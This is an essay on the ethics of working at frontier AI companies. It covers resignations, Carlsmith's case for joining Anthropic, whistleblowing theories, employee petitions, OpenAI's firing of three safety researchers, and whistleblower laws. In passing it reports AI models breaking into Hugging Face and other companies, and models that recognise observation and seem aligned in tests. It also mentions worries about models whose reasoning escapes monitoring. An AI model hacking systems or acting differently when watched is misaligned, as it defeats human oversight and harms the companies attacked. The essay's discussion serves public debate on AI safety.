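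Coxon, 27, spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt locked in a race. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, or become his to keep.

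Coxon objected to the AI race itself. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he calls joining it a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch from inside a private company. The journalist Ian Krietzberg complained that Coxon had revealed no specific wrongdoing, Fortune (2026) reports. This is true, and Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Carlsmith agrees with much of Coxon's objection, so they differ mainly over what someone who holds these views should do.

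### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith thinks the only viable reason for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He does not defend his job at Anthropic by pointing to new medicines or economic growth, because he thinks such benefits do not currently justify the risk.

1. Anthropic probably does more good than harm, given that other companies are also building AI.
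2. Even if it does more harm than good, a particular employee may still do good there.
3. People inside a company can help to restrain AI development, and the world also needs the safety research that companies do.
4. Money and colleagues may distort what he thinks and says, but he can limit this.
5. People may take his job as an endorsement of the company, but he can say publicly where he disagrees with it.

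He concludes that he may take the job as long as it seems to be his best way to help, and that he should leave if that turns out to be wrong.

### Does Anthropic do more good than harm?

Carlsmith thinks a leading AI company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of danger and setting an example for the industry. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that he is less sure of this than he would like, and that the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If most would be building the same systems at OpenAI, the world has gained a more careful company, but if many would be in universities or government, it may mainly have gained another competitor.

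Anthropic's safety policy is evidence both for and against the hope that a careful company can set an example for its rivals. In 2023 the company published a "responsible scaling policy", which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year, when doing so required little sacrifice. Carlsmith warned in 2025 that companies can revise such voluntary policies when competition gets fiercer. The race then got faster, and in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment that had applied whatever its rivals did, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Carlsmith distrusts any hope that relies on Anthropic acting well when doing so would cripple its business.

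He also considers whether Anthropic should act as it wants every company to act, which would mean stopping. He answers that some competitors would carry on regardless, so Anthropic's restraint could not be part of a policy they all share. This is a good answer where a rival is that determined, but Coxon told Axios that people at Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. He is hopeful about an agreement among American companies because the summer's break-ins by AI models have made it more feasible.

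### Can someone do good at a harmful company?

A safety inspector at a badly run mine may save lives even if the mine ought to close. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* makes the same point in a footnote. An employee normally strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so at a harmful company she should expect to do harm. But her particular work may do enough good to outweigh that harm. This is plainly right, and Oskar Schindler is a famous example. Anyone who defends a given job this way still has to show that its good outweighs its harm.

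Carlsmith questions how much his own job can help, because most of the danger from AI that escapes human control may come from models that disobey their instructions, and a better constitution does little about a model that ignores it. He replies that even an obedient model could cause a catastrophe by following badly written instructions, and that what the instructions say may affect how reliably a model obeys them. He also expects a constitution to matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. These reasons suggest the work could help, but they do not show that it will help much.

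Critics object more generally that safety work at AI companies mostly helps the companies keep building. A respected safety team reassures regulators, customers and recruits, so on this view a careful researcher may do more for the company's reputation than for anyone's safety. Safety techniques can also improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models easier to control and also helped turn them into popular chatbots.

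OpenAI's history suggests that safety staff can matter less than critics and defenders of taking such jobs assume. In spring 2024, several senior members of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned over a lack of support. The team had reportedly not received the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI dissolved the team and continued developing AI. If the company's reputation had depended heavily on these researchers, losing them should have hurt it more, and if they had had much influence, they would have received the computing power. So a researcher cannot assume that her presence does much harm by reassuring the public, or that it does much good.

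Good results may not be enough to make the job permissible. Carlsmith says he has a strong intuition that some safety researchers act rightly even at companies he thinks are worse than Anthropic, but he does not argue for it at length. If Anthropic's work is wrong, then on Lepora and Goodin's account he must justify his part in it. He has written about how dangerous he thinks the technology is, so he cannot claim ignorance. His defence must be that he reduces the danger more than he adds to it.

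### Working for restraint from outside

One reader commented that Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The reader thought Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, campaigning for an international treaty on superintelligence as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. The reader added that nobody could then accuse him of defending his employer.

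Carlsmith supports global limits, including a halt to superintelligence until people understand how to build it safely. But he points out that many proposals for a pause are meant to give people time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. He would not rely entirely on a pause long enough to do without such research. He adds that a company can help bring about a pause by publishing alarming results and backing regulation. A government that wants to negotiate a treaty will need such evidence.

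This shows that some safety researchers should work inside AI companies, but not that an additional one should. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and that this could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticise the company. He thinks he can do his particular work better there, and otherwise accepts the drawback. A researcher with more ordinary skills has less reason to accept it. Government institutes struggle to match the companies' salaries, so she may well be harder to replace at an institute than at a company.

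### Pay, shares and colleagues

AI companies pay their researchers very well, largely in shares. In the comments on Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong, one person puts Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Another asks why Carlsmith is comfortable taking shares at all. Someone whose work may show that a model is too dangerous to release should not stand to lose a lot of money by saying so.

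An Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly affects his decisions, and that he almost never thinks about it when he argues for something that would be expensive for the company. He worried more about other pressures, such as his friends' opinions and his wish to keep a secure, prestigious job. A reader objected that people often fail to notice what influences them. The objection is fair, but so is the employee's concern about social pressure, since a researcher who gave up her shares would still eat lunch every day with people who believe in the company.

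Carlsmith accepts that the conflict is real. He decided to take the shares for now, partly because he could donate a lot of money and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and helping his family. He promised to reconsider if his role changed.

Giving the money away does not remove the conflict. The same employee explains that Anthropic matches its early employees' donations of shares three to one, up to half of their holdings. A gift of shares worth $1 million brings charities $4 million, and if the share price fell 10 per cent before the gift, they would receive $400,000 less. An employee who cares more about those charities than about herself has even more reason to want the price to rise.

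Shares can even make a warning more persuasive inside the company, because an employee who calls for a delay can point out that she will lose money too. But outsiders are more likely to trust someone with no stake. Coxon could truthfully say that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's success, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Safety staff who are free to sell their shares can greatly reduce their conflict of interest by moving the money into a broad fund. The case for selling is strongest for the people who judge whether a model is safe to release.

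### Does the kind of job matter?

Carlsmith went to Anthropic to influence how Claude behaves, while Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so both may have made the right choice. If Coxon was right about the race, his research was speeding it up, and he could not claim that his daily work made anyone safer.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours bases its advice on this difference. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), its recommendation is "it's complicated". When it announced a new version in 2024, the charity said that events of the past year had made it more concerned about these employers. It still thinks that some jobs there are among the best for reducing the risk of catastrophe, and that most of the others may increase it.

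| Work | Likely effect on the danger | Advice to people who want to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models and better algorithms | Brings dangerous systems closer | Avoid, unless you have great trust in the company |
| Safety research and safety policy | Often reduces the danger, but may also speed up progress | Consider it seriously |
| Protecting models from theft | Probably reduces the danger at any company | Consider it seriously |
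| Sales, marketing, personnel and operations | Helps the company grow | Avoid, unless you have great trust in the company |

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, because the person hired is probably better at it than the runner-up and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. It also doubts that anyone should join a company mainly to change its culture. It suggests that applicants look for costly signs of good faith, such as large spending on safety, rather than rely on the opinions of current staff, who are likely to believe in the company. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles.

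Some people think nobody should do work that speeds up AI until there is a plan to make it safe. An adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes takes nearly the opposite view. About 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only a 6,000th, while what she learned could be worth much more to safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument, with good reason. Suppose the field's work creates a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the chance would fall in proportion if researchers left. Each one's share of the danger would be

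10% / 6,000 = 1 in 60,000.

A 1 in 60,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to about 133,000 expected deaths. A safety researcher who speeds up the field as much as the average author would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 60,000 to do more good than harm. Her share of the harm may be much smaller, since colleagues would do much of her work if she left, but that is equally a reason to doubt that she will make much difference to safety.

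Some of the advice is also dated. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2024 that work done after pretraining was less likely to bring dangerous systems closer. Companies have since made large gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and Coxon's appeal to his colleagues was about that kind of training. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. That connection is a reason to read the critics too, though it does not make the advice wrong.

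A job title is a poor guide to blame. In the benefits example, the lead researcher had a safety role, but the executives could not have released the agent without her signed technical approval. An engineer who made the model slightly faster may have contributed less to the wrong. Safety staff sometimes leave. Landymore reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned earlier in 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril".

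Support staff seem the least to blame, although 80,000 Hours warns its readers away from many of their jobs. Those readers want to spend their careers reducing the danger, and most could find other work, so selling subscriptions to Claude would be a strange choice for them. A cook in Anthropic's kitchen who has never thought about extinction plays a tiny part in what the company does and has no special duty to find out more. But a head of marketing who assures the public that the models are safe while privately doubting it may be more to blame than many of the engineers.

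### Rotblat and the bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised early in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. He describes months of torment over whether to work on one in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 1989). He asked his old professor in Poland, who refused to advise him but said he would not do it himself. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat decided that Hitler's opponents needed a bomb to deter him from using one. This race argument had an unusually clear limit, because it held only while Germany might succeed in building a bomb.

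Rotblat reached the laboratory at Los Alamos in January 1944. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. They were then America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day. The scale of the American effort also made Rotblat doubt that Germany could match it, but he stayed in case the Germans had found a shortcut. Late in the year James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him of intelligence that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of spying, then admitted it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

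Other scientists had also joined because they feared Germany, and Rotblat later collected their reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists put off any debate about its use until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

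Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's view that the Manhattan Project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to become a British citizen, and a diplomatic row over French scientists had given Chadwick a reason to remove foreigners from the British team. For some years after the war, Rotblat also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme. Wellerstein does not think this casts doubt on Rotblat's convictions. It does suggest that even a very conscientious person may leave late and for several reasons.

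Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. AI researchers cannot follow his example exactly, because their rivals have not given up, but they can learn from the colleagues who stayed and made the war with Japan their new reason to continue. A researcher who joined an AI company to keep it ahead of a reckless American rival, and now stays to keep it ahead of China, should ask whether any evidence would persuade her to stop. Putting off that debate until the technology works is also dangerous, because it may leave little time. The physicists who waited until after the first bomb test had three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

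What someone does after resigning can matter more than the resignation. Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, and because he could not explain why he had left, nobody took it as a warning. He had much more influence later as a founder of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

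### When staying is defensible

Someone who thinks her company may help kill everyone needs more than good intentions to justify staying. First, her work should have a real effect on the danger. She should be able to name a decision she changed or a finding of hers that made a model safer, and people outside the company who understand the work should agree that it mattered. A new employee can only predict whether she will have such an effect, so she might give herself a year to find out. Coxon would have found this test hard to pass while working in pretraining.

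She also needs to be free to speak. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its permission only to publish about his own work there. He could write what he liked about anything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He would treat losing this freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. The arrangement is good, but the exception covers the subject on which the public could learn most from him. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticise it, and Anthropic once had similar secret agreements. Both have dropped the practice, but a new employee should still check her contract for such terms.

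An employee who thinks AI dangerous should decide in advance what would make her leave, because each later compromise will look small compared with the last. Carlsmith is weakest on this point. He says that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, but not how anyone would know when. If he leaves, he expects it will probably be for more useful work elsewhere. In an interview quoted under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Holden Karnofsky explains why companies find it hard to set such a condition in advance. If an AI seemed able to take over the world and might want to, he would first ask what a pause could achieve, which is a political judgement.

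An employee can set simpler conditions for leaving, since she is deciding only for herself. She could resolve to resign if her managers told her to hide a result, or if the company released a model over its safety team's objections. She should write these conditions down and give them to a friend who works elsewhere, who can ask her awkward questions if she starts to relax them.

Finally, she must be able to afford to leave. Shares that vest in stages always give her a reason to wait a few more months. Carlsmith says he will try to live so that he could comfortably leave and see his shares lose their value. A researcher who earns half a million dollars a year can do the same, and has little excuse if she still can't afford to leave after a year or two. A junior employee who supports a family, or whose visa depends on the job, has a much better excuse, and may reasonably stay while she looks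 for another job.

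## When must employees speak out, and what happens to those who do?

An employee who stays at an AI company may learn something that outsiders need to know. In 2015, Tyler Shultz discovered that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving regulators and investors about its products, and he told a state regulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* uses his case to explain whistleblowing, in which an insider goes around the usual chain of command and discloses non-public information about illegal or immoral activity in order to solve the problem.

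Many business ethicists think whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their firms some loyalty. Ronald Duska argues that they owe none, since he sees a job as an exchange of labour for money. AI researchers who joined for the mission probably feel more loyalty than most employees, but a safety warning is hard to call disloyal when the company advertises safety as its mission.

Suppose an AI company's published rules forbid it to release a model until it has finished testing whether the model can break into computers. On a Friday, an engineer who wrote part of the test looks at the results and finds that half the runs are missing. On Monday the company releases the model and reports that the test is complete. Her colleagues may have finished the runs over the weekend. She doubts it, but she can't check because she no longer has access to the results.

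### Three theories of whistleblowing

The philosopher Richard De George, whose wording *DeGeorge's Conditions* reproduces, says engineers may go public about a product's safety if the harm is "serious and considerable", they have told their superiors, and they have then tried every channel inside the company, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable outsider, and good reason to think that publicity will prevent the harm. De George adds these last two conditions because whistleblowers often suffer. Shultz and his family, for example, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars dealing with Theranos's lawyers.

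On this theory, the engineer may go public if the model could do serious harm and her managers and the board have dismissed her concerns. She has no duty to do so, because she has no documents. This result is humane, but meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. She has to take her suspicion to the people who may have broken the rules, and they can then remove any remaining evidence.

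In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis argues that the standard theory, which bases the duty to blow the whistle on preventing harm, does not fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. Roger Boisjoly, for example, warned his managers for months about the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, but the public heard from him only after the shuttle had exploded in 1986, when it was too late to save the crew. Davis observes, in a passage that Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* quotes, that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". He concludes that their duty comes from their own complicity.

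Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Self Quiz*, a study aid for engineers, lists his conditions. A person must blow the whistle if what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must also be justified and true.

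The engineer seems to meet most of these conditions, since the company is using her test to reassure the public. But if her colleagues finished the runs over the weekend, her belief is false and she has no duty. She cannot find out whether they did. Davis's theory would be more useful to her if it required only good grounds for her belief.

Davis's theory also makes some odd distinctions. A colleague in the sales department who saw the same half-empty folder might have no duty, because his work contributes nothing to the false report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory covers only current insiders, so Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, would not count as a whistleblower. The theory also doesn't explain very well why governments protect whistleblowers, since the public wants to hear about dangerous products and has little interest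 in whether an engineer's conscience is clear.

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola (2018) argue that employees have a duty to report wrongdoing as part of their job when reporting belongs to the organisation's own practice of accountability. They think a lone act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, explains their reasoning. Everyone's role in an organisation depends on other people performing theirs, so one person's misconduct is a failure of the whole, and members should help the organisation to correct itself.

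This makes the engineer's task much easier, because she doesn't have to accuse anyone. She can report that the published document describes a complete test, that half of the test was missing on Friday, and that somebody should explain the difference. Whoever receives the report is responsible for finding out what happened.

Jing objects that the theory relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. A secretive organisation may have no reporting channel worth using. *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) raises a different objection to a closely related account by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, arguing that whistleblowing should remain a last resort and that people's duties vary with their role and power. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, partly accommodate such worries by combining two views, treating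 ordinary reporting as a duty and extraordinary public disclosure as a matter of conscience.

| Theory | May the engineer go public? | Must she do anything? | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De George | Yes, if the danger is serious and the board has ignored her | She need not go public | Documents, and good reason to think publicity would work |
| Davis | Yes, if she has the duty | She must reveal what she knows if her suspicion is justified and true | Working on something the company did not use for the release |
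| Ceva and Bocchiola | Perhaps, as an act of conscience | She must report the discrepancy through the organisation's channels | Channels that do not work |

Ceva and Bocchiola give the best advice for an employee who is first raising a concern. De George is more helpful if nobody answers her, but he sets one standard of proof for every audience. It seems reasonable to require much less evidence for a confidential report to a regulator than for going to a newspaper, because a mistaken story could ruin innocent colleagues, while a mistaken report might lead only to a few questions.

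### Uncertain, lawful and already admitted

De George had in mind products like the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank was prone to catch fire in rear-end collisions. AI differs from the Pinto in several ways that matter for these theories.

Nobody can be sure that an AI model will do the harm people fear. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the test was never finished. If it wasn't, she puts at 5 per cent the chance that the model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people, and she thinks a report to the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of getting the model withdrawn in time. With these invented figures, her report can be expected to save

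0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 lives.

She is probably wrong about the test, and even if she is right, there will probably be no attack. De George would say she has no duty to go public, which seems correct. But a phone call that saves ten lives on average hardly seems optional. That estimate is only as reliable as its inputs, so it is a stronger reason to ask somebody to check than to make an accusation.

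An engineer who has seen every test result could still be unsure whether a model is safe to release. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who warned in September that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them. They may therefore seem aligned in tests when they are not.

Much of what worries AI researchers is also legal. Davis requires a belief in serious moral wrongdoing, which need not be a crime, and someone who thinks the race to superintelligence is wrong may meet that condition every day. But the companies admit that the race exists and is dangerous, so Coxon had no secret to disclose when he resigned in protest. He lent his credibility to a warning that others had already given, which is valuable but is not whistleblowing in the usual sense.

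The public knows much less about particulars, such as which tests a model failed or who overruled the safety team. Companies usually keep these confidential, sometimes for good reasons. A document that proves a model can break into hospitals might also show a criminal how to make it do so, and a description of a new training method would help rivals. Such evidence is best given to someone who can examine it without publishing it. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the lawmakers behind three state laws, describes recent reports of AI agents hacking companies as a warning to everyone. These lawmakers already know about the general danger, so the useful information an employee can add is the detail of what happened at her company.

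### Petitions from Chicago to San Francisco

An employee who signs a petition with hundreds of colleagues is harder to single out, and she can ask for a change of policy without exposing secrets. Scientists on the Manhattan Project tried this in the summer of 1945. In June a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, urged the government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first on a desert or barren island before representatives of other countries. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control much harder to agree on. But four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that month that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

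Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, then wrote a petition to President Truman. In the version of 17 July, he and 69 other signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, as De George would want, but General Groves was slow to pass it on. Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

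By then the Chicago scientists had little to bargain with, because most of their work was done. They also could not appeal to the public without breaking wartime secrecy. But the Franck Report was largely right about the arms race. After the war, many of the same scientists campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress approved in 1946.

Google's staff were in a much stronger position in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI weapons. It needed these engineers, who could easily find other jobs, and the contract was small for a company of its size.

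The victory did not last, because other contractors took over the work and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* (2026), Maven can now manage every step from choosing a target to attacking it, and has let 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. The employees kept Google out of the project for some years, which was part of what they had asked for. If they also hoped to stop the project, they failed because other contractors could replace Google.

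In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed another petition about the military, "We Will Not Be Divided". Lee (2026) reports that it opposed using their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. It came during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar limits. By acting across companies, the signers at least addressed the weakness of the Maven protest, which was that one company's refusal means less if another accepts the work.

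In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They argued that because governments barely regulated AI, accountability depended on insiders (Stars and Stripes, 2024). To give staff the freedom to speak, they asked companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* also reports their complaint that companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid oversight.

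One of the letter's organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring. He said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI had already begun to abandon its non-disparagement agreements before the letter appeared, so that change was not entirely due to the letter. Few people signed the letter, but its demand for legal protection made progress when California passed a law on the subject the following year.

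### A petition that the bosses signed

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was far larger. Mowshowitz reproduces most of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" as AI takes over developing AI, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

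The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that they did not want a pause. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Staff had the support of some of their own bosses when they asked the government to act, so their request took less courage than Szilard's petition did.

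A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter therefore withheld their names, even though executives had endorsed the statement. Some may have worked at companies whose leaders had not signed, or disliked publicity, but others may have doubted that their employer's tolerance would last.

Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the petition on 4 August, when it had more than 1,300 signatures (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that people building AI increasingly agreed they might soon need to slow down, but the obstacle the signers had described remained.

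Coxon's resignation in September made some of these discussions public. A New York Times article, republished in The Irish Times, describes staff at several companies meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners. One new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, aimed to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the group, she asked staff who were thinking of leaving to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

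That leverage is collective, because a company can replace one engineer who refuses to train a model, but probably not 300 in the same month. Each engineer would take a smaller risk if she knew the others would refuse too, so a group can collect private promises to refuse that take effect only when enough people have made them. The group could tie the promises to a specific event, such as a release over the safety team's objections.

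Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX agreed with him. Two people told the newspaper that the companies feared that agreeing to slow down together would break competition law. President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a hoax, according to Wright, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept training more powerful models. So the employees and their supporters had changed what executives would say in public, but had not yet obtained the international effort they asked for.

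### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularised. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face that summer, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

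All three had spoken publicly about the danger. Korbak and Balesni were also campaigning to preserve "monitorability", people's ability to follow an AI model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and researchers fear that new designs will make this reasoning unreadable.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They deny leaking a story to the press about less monitorable designs. They write that Korbak tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still making up during the investigation. Balesni, they say, was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, told his managers what he was doing, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also say that OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's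 email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Korbak says his managers told him in a meeting that they were firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes they actually fired him for his warnings about monitoring. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports Balesni's claim that the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

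OpenAI replied on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company does not fire anyone for raising concerns and forgives good-faith mistakes. They did not describe the breach, and Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reason.

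Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company tired of its critics may look harder for a breach of its rules and find one. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. The company's history gave them some reason to. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers for leaking, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says this was a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. But a history of bad conduct does not prove that the researchers are right this time, and an employer may have legal reasons to keep quiet about a former employee.

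Unlike the usual whistleblower, the three researchers did not claim to have exposed a secret, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. This makes the case more worrying for colleagues who want to obey the rules. If the company had fired the three for sending documents to a newspaper, their colleagues would know what to avoid. Now, researchers who work with outside evaluators may decide to tell those evaluators less, whatever OpenAI intended.

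Ceva and Bocchiola argue that employees can have a duty to answer to their organisation only if it also answers to them, which helps to explain what went wrong. OpenAI could have given each researcher a written reason and let someone independent review the evidence in confidence. The company has said it agrees with all three of the letter's recommendations, which were to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve monitorability and protect open discussion. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so in any case.

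By November the disagreement had spread well beyond three people. Wright summarises an Axios investigation, based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources, into disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models. Some staff feared that these models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected that their leaders cared too much about winning the race. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others were confident that people would always be able to control them.

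Amodei had promised a few days earlier that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. Employees can hold him to that standard only if they can say when the company falls short of it. Many of them spoke to reporters anonymously, which suggests they did not feel free to say so openly.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually specify who may speak, about what, and to whom. An employee who gets any of these wrong can lose her protection even if everything she said was true.

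| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, or breaches of the law | Most other staff, contractors and disclosures to the press |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No special protection, but a general state law covers employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of the law, or specific dangers to public health or safety | Disclosures to the press |
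| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Employees who raise concerns about AI safety | AI safety concerns | Not yet in force |
| EU whistleblower rules, which apply to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and even shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that break no rule |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a specific danger | Disclosures to the press |

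SB 53 fits the case of the engineer with the half-empty folder well. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety rules and forbids them to make materially false statements about doing so. If her company released the model before finishing the test, it probably broke the law as well as its promise. She needs only reasonable cause to believe this, not proof. She can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let such employees report anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates.

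SB 53's own protection may not cover an employee whose ordinary job has nothing to do with safety. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the government about what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, but it does not help a product engineer who thinks a legal model is dangerous. Under SB 53, a danger counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

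The lead researcher in the benefits case would fall below that threshold, but in the United States she would have another option. Federal law protects people who expose fraud against the government and can give them a share of the money the government recovers.

NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that the law adds protections for employees who raise concerns about AI safety and requires large developers to undergo outside audits. The audits may help employees as much as the protections do, because an auditor can ask to see test results that an engineer would otherwise have to leak.

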